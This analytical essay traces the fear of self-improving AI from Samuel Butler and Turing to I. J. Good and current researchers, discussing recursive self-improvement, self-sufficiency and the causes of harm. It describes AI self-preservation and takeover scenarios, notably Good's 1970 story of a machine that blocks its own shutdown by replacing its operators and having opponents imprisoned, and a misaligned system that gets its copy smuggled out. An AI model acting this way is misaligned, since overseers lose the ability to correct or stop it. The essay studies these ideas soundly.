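# The fear of AI that improves itself and runs without human workers: its origins, the arguments, and the rival view that people are the main danger

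## What the fear claims

The fear of self-improving AI is that machines will learn faster than people, design their own successors and keep themselves running without human labour, and that people will be worse off as a result. Writers and scientists have voiced versions of it since the 1860s, and some of the people who build the technology today share it. Others think the main danger is what people will do with such machines.

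What sounds like a single prediction is really four:

1. Machines will learn faster than people.
2. They will improve their own design.
3. They will maintain and reproduce themselves without human workers.
4. The outcome will be bad for people.

Each needs its own argument, because evidence for one can leave another untouched. Each is also vaguer than it looks.

### Learning faster and designing successors

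Whether machines learn faster than people depends on whether speed is measured by time or by the amount of experience needed. Machines have been faster in time for a while. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a current model works through billions or trillions of examples in a training phase of weeks or months. But people may still need less experience to pick up something new. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job. Machines also have an advantage that people lack, because what one copy of a program learns could pass to every other copy, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out.

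Machines improving their own design is called recursive self-improvement, a term companies use loosely. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others count only AI that does the whole job autonomously. By the first definition, it has gone on for years. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the stricter definition (an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy) and says the company has not achieved this yet. A sensible definition between the two is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then does the same. People's share of the work can vary, so anyone who uses the term should state how much they still contribute.

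The word "self" is misleading because self-improvement isn't limited to a program rewriting its own code. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) also includes an AI that builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of improvement can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. As well as better code, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes improvement through data and through many AI systems that specialise and divide the work.

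Recursive self-improvement requires a program to get better at making further improvements to itself, a condition that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A program that only gets better at translation has improved, but that gain does not help it improve further.

An intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's phrase, is recursive self-improvement that speeds up, so that years of progress happen in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in this sense. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion. Suppose the second version of a system is 20 per cent better at AI research than the first, the third is 10 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The system would keep improving, but no version would be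 one and a half times as good as the first. An explosion needs sustained gains that arrive quickly. The paper concentrates on software partly because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### Running without people

Cotra proposes a test of whether machines could do without human workers. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every human to drop dead, it could use its chips, factories, power supply and robots to keep making copies of itself indefinitely. The test depends on what machines actually do as well as what they could do, so AI systems clever enough to run power stations fail it if people still run the stations and the robots to replace them do not exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches an economy that would pass, in which machines extract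 materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips for the AI that controls the robots.

Automating research would not by itself allow AI to run without human workers. Even if an AI company replaced its entire research staff with software and released a better model every week, those models would still need technicians in chip plants and electricians to maintain the buildings where they run. Anthropic acknowledges that recursive improvement alone implies no immediate change in how industrial production works.

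In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, meaning the chips, the chip factories, the power plants and everything else behind a running system, and sets three thresholds for each:

- Adequacy is the point at which output no longer falls to zero when the people leave.
- At parity, removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people.
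- At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

AI could reach supremacy in research while production without people was still at zero.

A system could also reproduce itself without human workers but never improve. A state-owned complex, for example, could do everything from mining quartz to assembling robots, and make the same chip and the same robot year after year. It would still be under human control, since a ministry would set its quotas and could order it to stop. Fast learning doesn't guarantee either kind of automation. A model could master every known protein structure in a week and still be no use for designing AI.

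AI could cause harm even if none of the other claims were true, since a poisoner could get help from a model that never improves again, and all the other claims could be true without harm following. Human extinction is more closely tied to self-sufficiency. An AI system that killed everyone before machines could maintain its hardware would stop running too, so Cotra argues that this outcome presupposes self-sufficiency. Lesser disasters do not require it, and she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks for them.

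Claims that are logically separate can still be causally linked. Cotra expects that AI that had automated its own research would learn new skills, including robotics and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. If that is right, the clumsiness of today's robots is not enough reason to doubt that factories will soon run themselves. A skeptic would also have to explain why millions of artificial researchers would fail to improve those robots.

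### Four causes of harm

"Bad for people" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. For anyone who wants to prevent the harm, its cause matters more than its size. Possible causes are an AI's hostility, its indifference or misaligned goals, deliberate misuse by people, and conflict between people.

Machine hostility means that a machine would want to harm people. Most people who have seriously argued for the fear predict something else, but hostile machines are common in films. For example, a city's control system might come to resent the engineers who keep resetting it and poison the water supply to make them suffer.

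An AI system can harm people without ill will if it is indifferent to them. For example, an operator might tell a system to run a data centre as cheaply as possible, and the system might take river water for cooling until the farms downstream fail, because its task takes no account of the farmers. This is a case of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals, or ways of reaching them, that its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways in which misalignment arises. In goal misspecification, people set a goal that poorly represents what they want, as with the data centre. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

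Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a cult might ask for the design of a pathogen and get a working one from a system that has not malfunctioned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse more narrowly, as something a user does against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company policing its customers, but it excludes a developer or government that uses its own system against its opponents. The broader definition rightly includes these cases, because a system that serves a dictator may be perfectly aligned with his intentions.

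Conflict and competition can cause harm that none of the parties wanted. Two rival states might each hand their missile defences to AI for fear of the other's faster reactions, and a false reading could then start a war that neither government ordered. Shah and colleagues would call this a structural risk, because no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system's safeguards would have prevented it. Self-improving AI could also motivate a conflict. Chan and colleagues note that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives its rivals a reason to act first.

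Real cases would mix these causes. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious outsider to smuggle out a copy of it. They put mistakes in a separate category, such as an AI agent that burns out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes of this kind.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want will also do what people who want to cause harm ask of it, unless something else stops those people.

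### How people build an AI model

A current AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

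The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the data, which can take a great deal of labour. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive run of computation, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human judges sometimes decide which outputs are good, but they aren't needed when a program can check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Engineers then combine the model with search tools, filters and an interface, release the product, and keep monitoring and updating it.

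Developers shape a model through examples and rewards, so they cannot fully predict how it will behave. Misalignment can therefore occur even when everyone involved is careful.

Anthropic divides the human work inside an AI company into engineering (writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* adds the staff who look for new training data and the teams who check that the finished model is safe. Some of these jobs look far from automation because they involve mundane tasks, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

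The chain is much longer outside the company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces it through chip design, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory, packaging, server assembly and cloud operation. At several of these stages, only a few firms can do the work. ASML, a Dutch company, holds a unique position in making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan is central to making advanced chips. No state or company is self-sufficient in AI hardware today, even with all its human workers.

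Robots already work in chip plants, partly because people shed dust and a single particle can ruin a chip, but the plants still need people. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) reports that a manager at a new Texas Instruments plant in Utah asked the dean of a nearby technical university for 800 trained technicians within a year to program the robots. The dean replied that he could not train that many so quickly.

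Besides the workers in the plants, the supply chain relies on the miners who dig the high-purity quartz for silicon wafers, the builders of data centres and the crews who run the power grid. Everything in the chain also wears out. Cotra compares the upkeep to that of a living body, because AI systems without people would have to repair and eventually replace all of it just to keep running.

### Who holds which view

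*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records disagreement among AI researchers about whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible, when they might come and how dangerous they would be. Chan and 21 co-authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, think an explosion driven by software alone is possible and preparation is urgent. 80,000 Hours describes two camps among those who expect acceleration. One, typically from mathematics and computer science, expects a software explosion within months and fears a sudden loss of control or concentration of power. The other, typically economists, expects chips and robots to drive change over 5 to 20 years and fears a gradual loss of human influence. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient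 AI is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, believes it might never happen. Sceptics doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that efforts to have AI train new AI have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps, and Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech on the companies' "hype train". Others worry more about human intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly agree with them, since they regard both misaligned AI and human misuse of obedient AI as severe dangers.

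Much of this disagreement is over four questions. Does each round of improvement by AI make the next one easier to find, or do discoveries get harder faster than extra artificial researchers can make up for? Could machines take over all the physical work, from mining quartz to making repairs, or does some of it depend on skills that only people have? Can a catastrophe happen without anyone intending it? And would rivalry drive companies and states to run the self-improvement loop before they can control it, or would the loop itself turn them against each other?

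## Machines as our successors: from Samuel Butler to Alan Turing, 1863–1951

In his 1844 novel *Coningsby*, the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli marvelled at "machines making machines" in Manchester's factories. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, traces that idea after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Within four years Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, had combined the idea with evolution and concluded that people were breeding their own replacements. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius.

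### Butler's letter

Butler begins by arguing that machines have developed much faster than animals and plants, comparing the lever, the wedge and the screw with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He suggests that a new "mechanical kingdom" has arisen, in which people's use of machines plays the role that natural selection plays among living things. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day make clocks extinct.

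Butler next argues that engineers keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for people. He later gave the example of the governor, which lets a steam engine regulate its own power.

If both trends continue, Butler argues, people will become the inferior race and will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He imagines machines free of greed, jealousy and ambition, with people as their patient attendants.

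Butler says this might suit people quite well. Farmers look after their animals because they need them, and machines would need people to fuel and repair them, build new machines and reuse the scrap of old ones. He proposes a thought experiment similar to Cotra's test of self-sufficiency. If humankind vanished, machines would fare at least as badly as the people of Britain would if every other animal there died and foreign trade stopped. The machines of 1863 plainly fail this test, which is Butler's whole reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly.

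Machines' dependence on people is a weak reason for Butler to expect them to treat people well, because it might not last. He first writes that the breeding of machines will always remain in human hands. A few sentences later he concedes that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people want them to and machinery already helps to make machinery. Machines would then no longer need people, and Butler gives no other reason to expect good treatment. Even dependence guarantees less than he suggests, since farmers depend on sheep and still slaughter them.

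Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He adds that if people reply that this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun. The only hostility in the letter is human hostility to machines, so Pessimists Archive's modern reprint, *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, is wrong to introduce it as a prediction of "hostile creatures".

It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant any of it. In the letter to The Press, he also claims that people's taste for meat has made farm animals happier, which is hard to read as sincere. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book on self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin report that commentators still disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. A printed copy of the letter, catalogued as Butler's *Darwin among the machines*, survives among Darwin's papers in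 Cambridge.

### Limbs and parasites

Butler attacked his own 1863 letter in *Lucubratio Ebria*, which The Press printed in July 1865. He wrote that "a previous correspondent" was wrong to treat machines as creatures that might triumph over people, and argued that they are extra limbs. In his view, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. He also thought that tools shape the people who grow up with them, so human bodies, minds and machines develop together.

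On the view that machines are extra limbs, the important differences are between people. A rich man can attach a steamship to himself and go to England when he likes, while a poor man's legs take him only a short way. Butler calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. If he is right, no rival species is coming, because a limb has no interests of its own, and whoever commands the most limbs has the most power. But he never deals with the self-regulation that had worried him in 1863. A spade stops when the digger stops, but an engine that governs itself needs less direction, and the less direction it needs, the less it resembles a limb.

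Butler put both views into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In it, a traveller finds a country whose people have destroyed their machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Butler said in a later preface to the novel that the 1863 letter was the first part he wrote.

In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and he expects no comparable improvement in people's minds or bodies. He also argues that machines might become conscious, since consciousness once arose on a planet that had none. His examples are a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. They also support the point that a thing can reliably pursue its own advantage whether or not it is conscious of doing so.

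The next chapter, *The Machines*, addresses the objection that machines must remain servants because people abandon those that fail to serve them. The author replies that owners have less choice than this suggests, since anyone who neglects to buy or invent better machines falls behind competitors who do, and may be ruined. People therefore fight the struggle for existence on the machines' behalf. He writes as though the machines had planned it ("they serve that they may rule"), but the mechanism requires no plan, because a mill owner buys a faster loom to keep up with a rival mill that has one.

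Taylor and Dorin describe these machines as parasites on their designers, because the machines advance by exploiting people's preference for material comfort. The treatise also raises the possibility that people could become parasites on machines, like aphids that tickle them. People can no longer easily give up machines. The author estimates that they would be extinct within six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge to make more.

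Butler has a good answer to those who say machines cannot reproduce. Red clover needs the humble bee to fertilise it, yet everyone agrees that clover has a reproductive system. People could play the bee's role for machines. Nor does a steam engine have to produce another steam engine by itself. Butler compares an engine to a city, since each of its parts comes from specialised machines that make only that part. On this view, a whole industry reproduces, rather than a single machine. Cotra treats reproduction the same way when she counts the chip factories and power plants behind an AI system. But Butler's machines still depend on people, and would die out without them as clover would without bees.

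Butler returns to the horse and the dog in the conclusion of *The Machines*, where the change is so gradual that people and machines never come into conflict. Most people accept it because they get better food and cheaper clothes. The Erewhonian who wrote the treatise doesn't deny that such a life could be comfortable, but he is horrified that anything should surpass his race and wants to destroy three centuries of inventions to prevent it. Both sides expect the same future but disagree about whether it is bad. Another Erewhonian answers him with the limbs argument of 1865, but worries that machines might protect people so well from competition that the human body would waste away.

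### Learning, repair and self-design

In a paper read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, described a machine that could learn. Its brain was a set of wheels. Whenever two of them turned at the same time, the machine joined them with a loose band, and each repetition tightened the band until one wheel would tend to turn the other. It could also learn from good and bad results. Marshall then supposed that the machine made others like itself, with small accidental differences. The copies that found fuel most easily would last longest, so natural selection would operate on them. A very powerful machine, he thought, might discover laws of nature unknown to people and dig for its own coal in places where nobody knew of any. He was trying to explain how minds work, and he suggested that his machines might evolve sympathy and moral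 character. Few people knew of the idea at the time, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* records that the paper was not in print until 1994.

George Eliot's final book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), includes a gloomier conversation in which the narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They take the jobs of the less skilled and eventually those of the cleverest people, while human bodies grow feeble from disuse. In the end, machines take over the planet and do everything people did, including something like speech, without being conscious. Butler thought Eliot had copied *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin think she may have reached the idea independently.

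E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, made repair the weak point of the machine in *The Machine Stops* (1909). People in the story live underground and rely on a global Machine for food, medicine and company. A mending apparatus fixes the Machine's faults, but when the apparatus itself breaks down, the Machine fails and its inhabitants are helpless. A system can therefore maintain itself for a long time without being self-sufficient, if it can't fix the part that does the repairs. The robots in Joseph Kelleam's story *Rust* (1939) face a similar limit. They outlive humankind, but they try and fail to build more of their kind before they corrode.

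In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots are made of living material, look human, and do most of the work in the factory that produces robots. But they don't have the formula for the living material, because the founder left it in a safe. After they rebel and surround the factory, the formula is the only thing the people inside have to bargain with, since the robots will die out without it. In the play, then, a workforce can run almost an entire production line and still be unable to reproduce itself. Taylor and Dorin note that Čapek is the only one of these writers to give much attention to human control over machine reproduction.

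S. Fowler Wright and John W. Campbell imagined machines that design their own successors. In Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines stop needing people to service them and begin to design their offspring, and Wright presents their takeover as the next stage of evolution. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) starts with people and machines working together peacefully. When invaders from another solar system attack, the machines design a more intelligent machine to stop them, which leads to a series of still better ones. One of the last two people alive consoles himself that the new kind of life can advance overnight, where flesh needed thousands of years. The final machine defeats the invaders, but by then no people are left. In Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), a humanlike race tells a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. The result looks after them so well that they lose their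 intelligence and manners and begin to worship it, so it leaves the planet for their own good.

Of these writers, only Čapek describes machines that hate people. His robots come to despise their masters only after a scientist experiments with giving them feelings such as pain and irritability. Eliot and Forster feared that people would decline and come to depend on machines, as Butler had in *Erewhon*. Wright expected machines to replace people. Campbell wrote one story of replacement and one of decline, with a well-meaning machine in each.

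### Turing's talk

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, knew *Erewhon* well. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of it, and she thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

Turing imagined machines that would learn. In a 1948 report he joked that an adult whose mind merely followed instructions would have no common sense and would obey the most ridiculous orders. In 1950 he proposed building a machine more like a child and educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He thought this method should be quicker than evolution because an experimenter can use intelligence to decide which changes to try.

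In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing assumes for the sake of argument that thinking machines are possible and asks what would follow. He says that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

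Turing's other writings help explain these steps. In 1948 he wrote that educating a person may take twenty years or more, and that a person in isolation develops no intellectual power. A machine that does not die would not have to pass its education on to a beginner, and machines that converse would have the contact with others that he thought intelligence required.

Turing's "therefore" is harder to justify, because machines could be cleverer than people without controlling them. In another BBC talk of 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he conceded that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, although humanity would still feel humbled. He doesn't explain how the machines would stop people from doing this or why they would want to. *Erewhon* suggests that people would depend on the machines too much to turn them off. If Turing was thinking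 of the slow bondage Butler described, the machines would gain control without a revolt. A lecture he gave in 1947 also suggests a gradual change. He divided the staff of a future computer into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it punched cards, and he predicted that the computer would gradually take over both jobs.

Turing's passage about control doesn't mention machines that design better ones. The machines in it advance quickly because they learn, live long and converse. Turing did not expect any of this soon. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

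Some scholars doubt that Turing was serious. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the remarks about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. Diane Proudfoot (2015) reads them as gentle mockery of people who panic about AI, though she grants that the humour has a serious edge. Turing does joke that his machines would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced since Galileo's day. He also assures intellectuals who fear for their jobs that they would have plenty to do, trying to understand what the machines were trying to say.

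Turing joked about machines overtaking people, but he most likely meant that they could, since he kept returning to the subject. From 1947 to 1951 he spoke or wrote every year about machines that might rival people, to mathematicians, in an official report, to The Times, in a philosophy journal and on the radio. In 1950 he wrote that he saw no useful purpose in concealing his beliefs. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, Cambridge, remembered that Turing often mixed jest and earnestness closely. It is less clear how firmly Turing expected machines to take control, since he introduced that prediction with a supposition and referred to a satirical novel for the details. He called it a danger that could cause anxiety, but he didn't treat it as a catastrophe, and he made fun of people who refused to believe in thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful.

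### What the analogy with evolution proves

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and a difference in how many offspring each variant leaves. Machines meet all three conditions in a way, but mostly because people change, choose and copy them. Asa Gray, Darwin's American colleague, had illustrated this with boats in 1860, in a passage that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes at length. An owner varies a boat by fitting a new rudder, and owners select the best boats for each purpose and improve them further. For inheritance, Gray had to write "if boats could engender", because boats don't reproduce and shipwrights have to copy them.

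The analogy does show that small improvements can accumulate into a result that nobody planned. The people who refined thirteenth-century clocks did not intend to produce the pocket watch. It also shows that machines could change the world without malice, plans or consciousness, since natural selection has none of these.

Butler's argument does not establish that machines will rule, because human buyers select machines for whatever traits they want, as people did when they bred the dog. By Butler's own comparison, machines in 1863 were the livestock and people the breeders, so the natural prediction is that machines will become better servants. In 1910 the editor of *Century Path*, an American Theosophist magazine, objected to such analogies, arguing that human technology evolves only through conscious human selection.

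Butler's best reply is his argument about competition in *Erewhon*. Each buyer chooses freely in a narrow sense, but no buyer chooses where the whole process goes, and anyone who stays out of it is at a disadvantage. This is a sound argument that people will grow more dependent on machines. Concluding that machines will rule requires another premise, though, because people can depend on something that has no power to command them. A city depends on its water pipes, for example, and would be in serious trouble within days if they failed.

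Marshall's version comes closer to supplying that premise. His machines copy themselves, and those that find fuel survive, whether or not anyone likes the result. Selection would then favour machines that are good at keeping themselves going, even if nobody had designed them to want anything. But this assumes that the machines already reproduce without human help, which neither Butler's engines nor Čapek's robots without their formula could do.

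Butler was right that machines were changing faster than animals, and if human abilities stay roughly where they are, any machine ability that keeps rising will eventually pass them. But the argument from speed is also incomplete, because human inventors produced all the progress he described. That progress doesn't show how fast machines would improve without people, or whether some machine abilities would stop improving before they reached the human level.

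Wright and Campbell avoid these difficulties by replacing selection with design. A machine that can design its successor needs no buyers and no long series of generations. Their stories depend on a machine being able to produce something better than itself. The American author Wilford Hall had denied this in 1891, writing that no inventor expects a machine to evolve inventions more complex than itself. Taylor and Dorin credit John von Neumann with refuting him about fifty years later. But Campbell's chain of machines requires more than greater complexity, because each new machine must also be a better designer than the one that built it.

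## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and its later versions

Campbell's chain of machines works only if each machine is a better designer than the one that built it. Irving John Good, a British statistician, argued that real machines would meet this condition. He had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men played chess there and talked about intelligent machines.

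Good may have owed the idea to Turing. Good traced it in his own references to a book review he published in 1951, the year of Turing's talk about machines taking control. But in an interview published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he said that his best-known paper on the subject was provoked by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb and by the Perceptron, an early neural network that IBM had asked him to evaluate.

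### What Good wrote

Good (1959) made the argument in a few sentences of *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM. Once a machine is good enough, he argued, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would have to work any more. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

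Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a route to such a machine. He observed that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but one with the baby Newton's intelligence would cost only a small percentage more than one with an ordinary baby's. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, Good expected medicine and other difficult fields to make huge advances every month.

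The argument from evolutionary time is weak. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so the time it took is a poor guide to how hard each step would be for an engineer. Good's 1962 version is still more informative than the famous 1965 version, because in it he explains what the machine has to learn before it can improve on itself.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wrote that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. The passage ends with "Oracles of the world unite!", so he was at least half joking.

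The best-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens by claiming that the survival of humankind depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wanted the machine built, though people now quote the paper mostly as a warning. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen before the end of the twentieth century.

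Good also tried to put a monetary value on the machine. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that the value could be negative, since the machine might make people redundant instead.

Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out this proviso and the opening sentence of Good's paper. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, for example, Yudkowsky (2013) ends the quotation just before the proviso.

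By 1970 Good was less inclined to rely on the machine's docility. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes at length an essay in which he considered the suggestion that people could always switch off the power, which Turing had thought might work. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. It could ridicule its opponents and later, if necessary, have the state imprison or execute them. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

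In this story the machine frees itself from human workers because they can reach the switch, and it needn't be hostile to them to do so. The plan works only if people keep taking the machine's advice, and Good doesn't explain why nobody would become suspicious when it proposed giving those workers' jobs to robots. He would probably answer with his comparison to politicians, who also gain power through a series of appointments that each look reasonable.

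In the same essay, Good considered what would happen if people died out and the machines were not conscious. The machines' society would go on in a complex way, with nobody to take an interest in it. He put the value of this "zombie world" at zero, and preferred it to human societies in which most people live in misery. He also called for an association to study the implications, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

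Good seems to have later changed his mind about the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. The evidence is a single document, written in 1998 when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good says he wrote the sentence during the Cold War and now suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings.

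Barrat shares this pessimism and was writing a book to argue for it, so he had a reason to overstate his discovery. But he quotes Good's words, and Pendleton had told him about the change of mind before she found the paper. Good's word "suspects" is milder than the U-turn Barrat describes. The danger was also not new to Good, who had written about extermination in 1959. He seems to have lost hope in politics. In 1962 he could imagine rival machines merging under a world government, but in 1998 he thought nobody could stop the machines because of rivalry.

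### The argument in steps

Good's argument of 1965 takes up three sentences, and the gaps are easier to see in a list:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. (Unstated) Its skill in design carries over to designing minds, including minds better than its own.
4. (Unstated) Each gain in intelligence makes the next gain no harder.
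5. (Unstated) There is no ceiling near the human level.
6. Therefore each machine will design a better one, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Because an ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people at everything intellectual, it also surpasses them at design, and the only question is whether anyone can build it. The definition is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that was better than people at designing such machines would be enough, even if it was worse at other intellectual tasks. The definition also leaves out physical work, though someone or something has to build what the machine designs.

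### Building the first machine

B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

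Good gave no evidence for the figure, but he didn't need any, because a machine that matched one good researcher would be worth building even at a very high price if its owner could copy it. The copies would not have to be raised or educated. Bowden compared the cost of one machine with the cost of one person, which is the wrong comparison for software.

A more basic objection is that machines cannot think at all. Chalmers (2010) gives two replies in *The Singularity*, a careful philosophical version of the argument. The brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently powerful computer should be able to simulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Neither reply includes an estimate of how long this will take. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires biology can accept both, because the explosion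 depends on what the machine can do, not on whether it is conscious.

Chalmers breaks Good's argument into three stages: machines will reach human-level intelligence, they will soon go beyond it, and those machines will lead to others that are far beyond it. He attaches an exception to every stage, because a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop could prevent it. He also allows more time than Good did. In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) concludes that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions stop the process.

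Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and science fiction writer, added other routes to the first stage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, which made it easier to reach. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between a person and a machine, or biological improvements to the brain. He considered it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a pure AI, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. If he was right, an explosion is more likely than Good's argument suggests, but people might be part of the superhuman intelligence that results. That fear differs from Butler's original one and is closer to his second thoughts about the rich man with a steamship attached to him.

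Good's predicted dates, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century, both passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has four years left. The missed dates show that Good underestimated how hard it would be to build the first machine, but they aren't evidence of what would happen once somebody had built it.

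### Machines that design better minds

A machine could design bridges better than any engineer and still be unable to design a mind. Even a machine that designed minds better than people do might be unable to design one better than its own. People, the best designers known, have this limitation too. They have tried to raise clever children for thousands of years but still cannot design a cleverer child.

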